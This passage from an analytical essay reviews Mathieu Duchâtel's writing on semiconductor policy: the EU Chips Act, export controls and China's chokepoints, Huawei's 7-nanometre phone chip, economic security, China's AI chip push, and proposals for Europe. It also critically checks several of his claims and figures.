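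Duchâtel thought the important part of the Act was its treatment of state aid. EU law normally forbids governments to subsidise factories in ways that distort competition. The Act would let them cover up to the whole "funding gap" of a plant that was the first of its kind in Europe, meaning the public money needed to get it built there. He saw that this favoured countries with large budgets, and Intel had just chosen Magdeburg in Germany for an advanced factory. He wanted quick decisions on state aid, a better-funded Chips Fund for young companies, and training concentrated in existing centres such as Grenoble, Dresden and Eindhoven.

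Bruegel's *Europe's promised semiconductor subsidies need to be better targeted* (2022) objected that the Act emphasized production too much and research too little. Later events have given this some support. Intel cancelled its Magdeburg plant in 2025, while TSMC went ahead in Dresden with a factory for less advanced chips, mainly for cars and industry. By 2024 the Commission was forecasting a share of only 11.7% in 2030. According to Duchâtel and Sel's *A New Economic Security Consensus?* (2026), it was revising the Act by March 2026.

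The second paper, *Technology transfers* (Duchâtel 2022), examined how technology leaves Europe. Existing controls were patchy, with five countries accounting for 90% of the 265 foreign investments that the EU's new screening system had recorded by June 2021. The system could still work well, as when Italy blocked a Chinese purchase of LPE, a maker of chip equipment, after the Commission, Sweden and the Netherlands gave their views. Sales to China also needed attention. Institut Montaigne's French summary says that in 2019 China imported €655 million worth of European military technology and equipment requiring licences, despite the EU's 1989 arms embargo.

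Duchâtel was more worried about knowledge that passes through universities and joint research, where Japan had much stricter rules. He proposed that the EU work with Japan and the United States, especially on new technologies that had military uses but were not on existing control lists. Che reported in the South China Morning Post that Duchâtel thought diplomacy had never properly addressed forced technology transfers, which left the EU to act on its own. He also warned that Washington often made exceptions for American companies at its allies' expense.

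A three-way arrangement did follow in early 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands agreed to align with American chip controls, but it did not include the EU. In *Europe in the New World of Export Controls*, Duchâtel (2023) described sharp criticism of the agreement in Europe, where some accused the Dutch of bypassing the EU on a matter of trade policy.

### The siege and the 7-nanometre chip

Duchâtel (2022) returned to China's side of the contest that September in *Great Power Chokepoints*. The note opens with a Chinese policy slogan about "assaulting the fortress" of core technologies. He pointed out that China is the attacker in this slogan, not the side under siege. He described Washington's aim as staying two to three generations ahead and keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military. He concluded that the chokepoints would hold if governments strictly enforced their controls, and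 that China was unlikely to remove them suddenly in the medium term. He thought breakthroughs were more likely in new materials or in ways of combining several chips, and that leaks through recruitment and research cooperation would be the hardest to stop.

Less than a year later, in August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. In 2021 Duchâtel had written that Chinese foundries "will not be able to develop 7 nm nodes" if controls kept advanced EUV machines out of China. The controls did keep them out, but SMIC made the processor with older ASML lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

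He could have avoided this mistake, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process had not used EUV either, and Huawei had sold phones with chips made with that process in 2018. In his March 2022 paper, he more accurately credits EUV with making production possible "below the 7 nm node".

The phone chip also shows a problem with his condition about strict enforcement. Enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough, because they were too narrow and had left ASML free to sell China many of the older machines.

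His broader judgement has held up better. SMIC had worked around the EUV chokepoint but not removed it, and getting much further with the same method is expensive. TSMC was already making 3-nanometre chips when the phone came out, so China was still about two generations behind, a gap within the range Washington wanted. But SMIC's 7-nanometre process was also good enough to make AI chips for Huawei.

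China also made some progress on design software. Huawei said in March 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. The most advanced designs still depended on foreign suppliers.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group linked to Xi's old university, had defaulted on its bonds. In 2021, Duchâtel thought a bailout would show that Beijing still tolerated reckless and wasteful investment, while letting the group fail would show that it had changed its approach. Beijing took a middle course, putting the group through a court-supervised restructuring, and a state-backed consortium took it over in 2022.

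## Economic security and China's AI chips, 2023–2026

From 2023, Duchâtel wrote less about individual chokepoints and more about economic security as a whole. The European Commission proposed an economic security strategy in June 2023, but European governments did not agree on what the term covered. He contributed three papers to the debate. In late 2025 he went back to Chinese sources to see how Beijing was pursuing its own AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models.

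### Three papers on economic security

The first paper, Institut Montaigne's *Economic Security* (2023), took Japan as a model. A Japanese law of May 2022 lets the government subsidise critical goods, screen the equipment that infrastructure operators install, and keep patents with military uses secret. Duchâtel found four subjects missing from EU–Japan cooperation: supply chains, industrial policy, economic coercion and controls on technology transfer. Japan wanted to link its talks with the EU to the Trade and Technology Council, a forum the EU and the United States had set up in 2021. The EU was reluctant to add a third party to a process that had yet to produce results, so he looked at alternatives, including a separate EU–Japan council. He also thought Europe should reconsider its reluctance about industrial policy in light of Japan's example. The Japanese government was covering up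 to 40% of the estimated $8.6 billion cost of a TSMC factory in Kumamoto.

In *Demystifying Economic Security*, Duchâtel (2024) tried to set limits to the concept. He started from realist theory, in which a national security threat is one that endangers the survival of the state, as recessions and bankruptcies rarely do. Some hostile acts don't threaten a state's survival but make it easier to coerce, as when Russia used a gas debt in 1993 to get part of Ukraine's Black Sea fleet. He concluded that governments should intervene in the name of economic security only in exceptional, targeted cases. Most Europeans took a similarly narrow view, while the United States, China and Japan also included competitiveness and technological superiority in the concept.

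He then listed five strategic issues that Europeans were leaving to technical experts:

- gaps in the Commission's strategy, which left out industrial policy, foreign laws that reach beyond their own territory, and Europe's policy in the Indo-Pacific
- Europe's position between the United States and China
- cohesion within the EU, especially the division of powers between the Commission and member states
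- cooperation between governments and companies, which were wary of sharing confidential information about their suppliers
- the lack of public debate ahead of the 2024 European elections

Duchâtel wrote that there could be no economic security without a more ambitious industrial policy. This fits badly with his definition, because long-term subsidies for chips and batteries are hard to call exceptional. His later advice went further in the same direction.

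The second Trump administration had let the TTC lapse by the time of the third paper. Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025), which he wrote with Dellatte and Godement, drew on interviews in Brussels with TTC participants. It credited the council with closer cooperation on investment screening and export controls, particularly against Russia, and with an early warning system for chip supplies. One European official said the Commission had learned more from Washington than from European companies, because American law can compel firms to disclose information. The officials it quotes are all European and anonymous, so the paper lacks the American view of the council.

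The council had ten working groups but could not make binding agreements, and it did not stop the Biden administration from acting alone. In January 2025 Washington issued AI export rules that gave ten EU countries easy access to advanced American processors and restricted access for the other 17. Duchâtel and his co-authors advised the EU to build up its own economic intelligence, continue technical talks with Washington where useful, and find more partners elsewhere.

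### Overcapacity as a deliberate tool

*Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), the 24th issue of *China Trends*, came out in November 2025. Duchâtel wrote the introduction and an article on AI chips. Filip Šebok, of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, covered China's response to American controls, and Jeremy Chang, who runs a research institute in Taiwan, covered industrial policy.

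Duchâtel noted that chips were the only one of Made in China 2025's ten priority sectors where the government had missed its targets. Some in the industry saw this as proof that American controls worked, while others thought China would catch up anyway. He said Chinese experts were more interested in which of their own government's policies would bring self-reliance and eventually dominance.

In his introduction, Duchâtel called overcapacity "intentional inefficiency". The central government sets a goal, and local governments in places such as Hefei, Wuxi and Wuhan invest in competing firms, which together build more capacity than the market needs. Prices fall, the weaker firms fail, and Beijing consolidates the survivors into national champions that are large enough, and sell cheaply enough, to win markets abroad. Duchâtel thought outsiders were wrong to treat the waste as a fundamental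 weakness.

Chang describes almost the same sequence but argues that the incentives facing local officials make overcapacity inevitable, whether or not the central government wants it. The difference matters for trade policy because foreign complaints are unlikely to reduce a surplus that Beijing plans, whereas Beijing may have its own reasons to restrain local governments if they are the cause.

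There are signs that it was doing so. Chang reports that the third round of the state's Big Fund gave local governments a much smaller role, and that Beijing reportedly planned to merge about 200 makers of chip equipment into around ten. Duchâtel's account allows for this, since he calls the duplication temporary. But his account shows only that Beijing tolerated the surplus for a time and then used it. Showing that Beijing intended the surplus from the start would require evidence of planning, and his introduction attributes the idea to "many Chinese analysts" without naming any.

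### Compulsory customers for Chinese chips

Shanghai first required publicly owned data centres to buy half their chips from Chinese producers, and Beijing extended the rule to the whole country in the summer of 2025. In November, Beijing told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign components, while officials would consider projects further along case by case. Companies such as Huawei, Cambricon and Biren thus gained guaranteed customers while they were still improving their products. Duchâtel compared this with Huawei's rise in telecommunications, which also began with public contracts in China.

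Reuters reported the November order citing unnamed sources. Šebok, writing in the same issue as Duchâtel, said China had "supposedly" issued it, but Duchâtel stated it as fact, and did so again the following March. If the report is right, the order is also a sign of weakness, because data centres that preferred Chinese chips would not have needed one.

### Huawei, StepFun and the software problem

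Duchâtel's article on AI chips relies heavily on the Chinese news site Guancha's analysis of an alliance of AI and chip companies, including Huawei, that launched in Shanghai in July 2025. One of the central companies is StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer. Duchâtel misreads its Chinese name, 阶跃星辰 (Jieyue Xingchen), as "Jiepai Xingchen" and describes the company as a model, when the model is StepFun's Step 3. These errors do not affect his argument, but they are awkward in a periodical devoted to reading Chinese sources closely.

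The alliance was trying to solve a software problem. Developers write and tune AI models for particular chips, and most Chinese developers had used Nvidia's. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, had optimised its V3 model for Nvidia's H800. Alibaba's Qwen ran best on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American limits. Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips means redesigning algorithms and rebuilding the software tools used in training. Chinese chipmakers therefore need developers to switch, but developers have little reason to until the chips and tools are good.

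The alliance responded by developing models and chips together. StepFun had already adapted Step 3 to Huawei's Ascend 910B. Guancha called this approach "system thinking" and considered it a critical advantage for China, although the article also prints that judgement as a highlighted quotation without saying whose it is. Step 3 shows that a Chinese company can adapt a model to a Chinese chip, but it provides little evidence about whether the results are competitive or whether developers with access to Nvidia's chips would do the same.

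Duchâtel was more cautious than Guancha. He thought China's effort was "bound to yield results", but that catching up with Nvidia would be long and difficult. Huawei planned to double production of its Ascend 910C by 2026, but he cited a Bloomberg report that its upcoming chips would deliver only 6% of the performance of Nvidia's best. The largest American AI companies were running clusters of up to 100,000 processors, while Chinese developers still relied on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

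Šebok's article quotes a Chinese researcher, Zhang Xin, who said that the 910C outperformed the H20. Both comparisons may be right, since Zhang was comparing Huawei's chip with one that Nvidia had deliberately weakened.

Some Chinese experts hoped to avoid the race for smaller transistors by improving how chips are designed, combined and packaged, areas where they thought competitors started from more equal positions. Duchâtel pointed out that TSMC was far ahead in advanced packaging, and South Korean firms in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. Huawei was working with the Chinese companies Tongfu and ChangXin to close those gaps.

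### Forecasts presented as plan targets

The introduction also lists figures for 2030 as targets in the fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which sets China's economic goals for 2026 to 2030. Chip sales would exceed 2.4 trillion yuan (about €288 billion), and annual output would reach 600 billion chips. China would master every step of production below 22 nanometres, achieve breakthroughs at 3 to 10 nanometres, and have half the world's capacity at mature nodes.

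Duchâtel's own article more carefully attributes most of these figures to Li Xianjun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and says it is uncertain whether they were Li's forecasts or goals from a draft of the plan. Li's text dates from April 2025, six months before the party leadership published its recommendations for the plan. The article's footnote for the 50% figure instead cites a report by MERICS, the Berlin institute.

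The figures are therefore better read as forecasts. Li's sales figure is not extravagant, since it implies growth of about 10% a year from the 1.23 trillion yuan of 2023. The claim about production below 22 nanometres is harder to interpret because, taken literally, it would include the 3-nanometre node, where Li expected only "breakthroughs". When Duchâtel wrote about the plan again in March 2026, he mentioned company mergers and exemptions from import duties, but none of these figures.

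### Would China change course if controls eased?

Duchâtel's boldest conclusion was that American policy would not alter China's direction. "Access or no access, the ultimate goal remains the same," he wrote.

Washington had changed direction several times that year. It banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in July in return for 15% of the revenue. In May it withdrew the Biden administration's AI export rules and restricted sales of chip design software. It lifted the software restrictions in July, when Beijing agreed to speed up shipments of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Beijing had thus used its control of rare earths to regain access to design software, which Duchâtel had singled out in 2021 as one of China's two main chokepoints. In late October, Trump and Xi agreed to postpone some of their newest controls for a year, but Nvidia's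 most advanced chips, the Blackwell series, still could not be sold to China.

Duchâtel relied partly on Hao Min, a law school dean at the University of International Relations in Beijing, for the claim that China would keep going regardless. Hao compared chips with optical instruments, which China once bought from the West at very high prices and now makes itself. He argues that Washington eases controls once Chinese products are nearly as good and as cheap. The comparison is weak because his examples are submarine targeting devices and a space telescope, which the state orders in small numbers whatever they cost, while AI chips have to be reliable and affordable in mass production.

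Zhang Xin's argument is more useful because it separates China's goal from its pace. Zhang thought that China's progress had become irreversible, but that H20 sales could temporarily slow the switch to domestic chips. If so, American policy still affects how fast China moves, even if Beijing's goal is fixed. Duchâtel's conclusion is about the goal, so it does not show that easing controls would make no difference.

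Chinese experts also had little freedom to contradict him. Duchâtel acknowledged that Beijing hides its doubts from foreigners, and a Chinese journal would probably not publish an argument for permanent dependence on Nvidia. Experts could disagree about methods, though. Li, for example, thought policy focused too much on American chokepoints and too little on competitiveness.

Events over the next few months supported Duchâtel's view of the aim. By March 2026 the United States had allowed exports of some H200 chips, which are much more powerful than the H20. Beijing responded with protectionist measures to make sure Chinese AI chips still found buyers.

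### What export controls achieved

That month, Duchâtel and Sel concluded that export controls had so far preserved America's lead in computing power. Huawei could not match Nvidia in chip design, SMIC was having trouble producing enough usable chips per wafer, and Chinese toolmakers could not supply reliable machines, so factories were buying second-hand foreign ones. But they also called the controls a "catalyst" for Chinese suppliers. Factories that could no longer buy Western equipment tried Chinese equipment instead, and Chinese toolmakers gained market share despite their machines' faults.

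Both effects can occur at once. A factory can lose output today because its tools are worse, while the toolmaker learns from having it as a customer. The controls then delay China's progress, and their value depends on how quickly the suppliers improve and what Washington and its allies do in the meantime. The article does not estimate either.

Its evidence for the first effect is also incomplete. China's difficulties are consistent with successful controls, but SMIC was already years behind TSMC before Washington restricted it. The case would be stronger with an estimate of where Chinese firms would be if they had kept access to foreign tools. The evidence for the second effect is incomplete too, since subsidies and compulsory purchasing would have helped Chinese suppliers even without sanctions.

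Duchâtel and Sel estimate Chinese public support for the chip industry at between €87 billion and €140 billion from 2014 to 2024, and total American public support at close to €100 billion. Chinese firms making chips at 28 nanometres or below can be exempt from corporate tax for up to ten years once they become profitable.

For the United States, they add $1.4 trillion of promised investment from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea by 2030, which they describe as money for chip production and related infrastructure. That overstates the sum going to chips. The total includes $250 billion in Taiwanese credit guarantees and a $350 billion South Korean deal explicitly focused on shipbuilding, and only part of Japan's $550 billion is for semiconductors.

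### The threat at mature nodes

Europe's more immediate problem was with mature-node chips. China was adding capacity to make power and analogue chips, where European companies had long been strong, and Duchâtel and Sel expected Chinese foundries to sell below world prices. STMicroelectronics and Bosch had announced job cuts in Europe, citing Chinese competition as well as energy and other costs.

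According to the article, China will have 39% of world capacity for these chips by 2027, and it has capacity for 4 million wafers a month, against about 3.3 million "planned" in the rest of the world. If those were the totals, China's share would be 55%. For 4 million wafers to be 39%, the rest of the world would need capacity for about 6.3 million. The most likely explanation is that the 3.3 million figure covers only some foreign capacity, perhaps just new factories.

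The 39% figure is old but safer to use because its origin is clear. Duchâtel took it from a January 2024 newspaper report and cited it that year. He applied it then to chips beyond 28 nanometres, but in the 2026 article it refers to chips above 22 nanometres.

### Four proposals for Europe

Duchâtel and Sel used the American and Chinese examples to make four proposals as the Commission prepared to revise the Chips Act:

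1. **European preference.** The EU would reserve public money and major contracts for goods with a set share of their value made in Europe. It could also reject suppliers that create excessive dependence, and set environmental standards that favour European production.
2. **Tax breaks.** The largest benefits would go to companies that invest heavily, expand production and succeed commercially.
3. **Trusted suppliers.** Foreign firms would get preferential access to European support if they invested substantially in Europe and helped to make its supply chains more resilient.
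4. **A market for European hardware.** Five planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres, would reserve part of their capacity for processors designed in Europe.

The first proposal differs greatly from the exceptional measures Duchâtel defended in 2024. He argued for it mainly on political grounds, saying that American and Chinese nationalism would help persuade Europeans to accept it. That may be true, but it does not show that the benefits would exceed the higher prices buyers might pay. He and Sel admitted that such rules needed careful design in the chip industry, and that complicated rules could drive investors to the United States. The third proposal is meant to reduce that risk by keeping the system simple and open to foreign companies.

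Tax breaks would be harder for the EU to introduce than for the United States or China, because member states set their own corporate taxes. A common scheme would need approval from all 27 governments, including those that already attract companies with low rates.

The fourth proposal resembles China's rule for data centres but is milder. Duchâtel and Sel thought full independence from Nvidia was "neither realistic nor strategically clever", and wanted to move gradually towards European alternatives. They suggested easier access to electricity and faster permits to offset the initial difficulty of using other hardware. However, China already had Huawei and several other AI chip designers when it guaranteed them customers. The European plan depends on processors good enough to fill the reserved capacity, and the article does not name any.

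### Views on AI regulation

Duchâtel usually writes about AI as a source of economic and military power. In 2024, for instance, he warned that stopping civilian buyers from passing technology to military users was becoming even more important, particularly in AI. Institut Montaigne's list of his publications, which runs to March 2026, includes no titles about AI safety or AI regulation.

His clearest position on regulation is in the 2025 paper on the TTC, which he wrote with Dellatte and Godement. They wanted to shift the debate on AI and digital platforms "from regulation to innovation cooperation". They thought European "regulatory overreach" was putting innovation at risk, and were particularly concerned about the growing number of obligations on companies during AI model training. They proposed agreements with American companies on specific projects, and spaces where developers could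 experiment and correct mistakes during training.

They still wanted international standards to follow the principles of the EU's AI Act as far as possible, and users to be better protected against misleading content, opaque algorithms and manipulation, even if this caused friction with Washington and Beijing. The paper does not discuss whether advanced AI systems could themselves be dangerous or escape human control. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among Institut Montaigne's corporate members when the paper appeared, and all four stood to gain from lighter obligations on AI developers.
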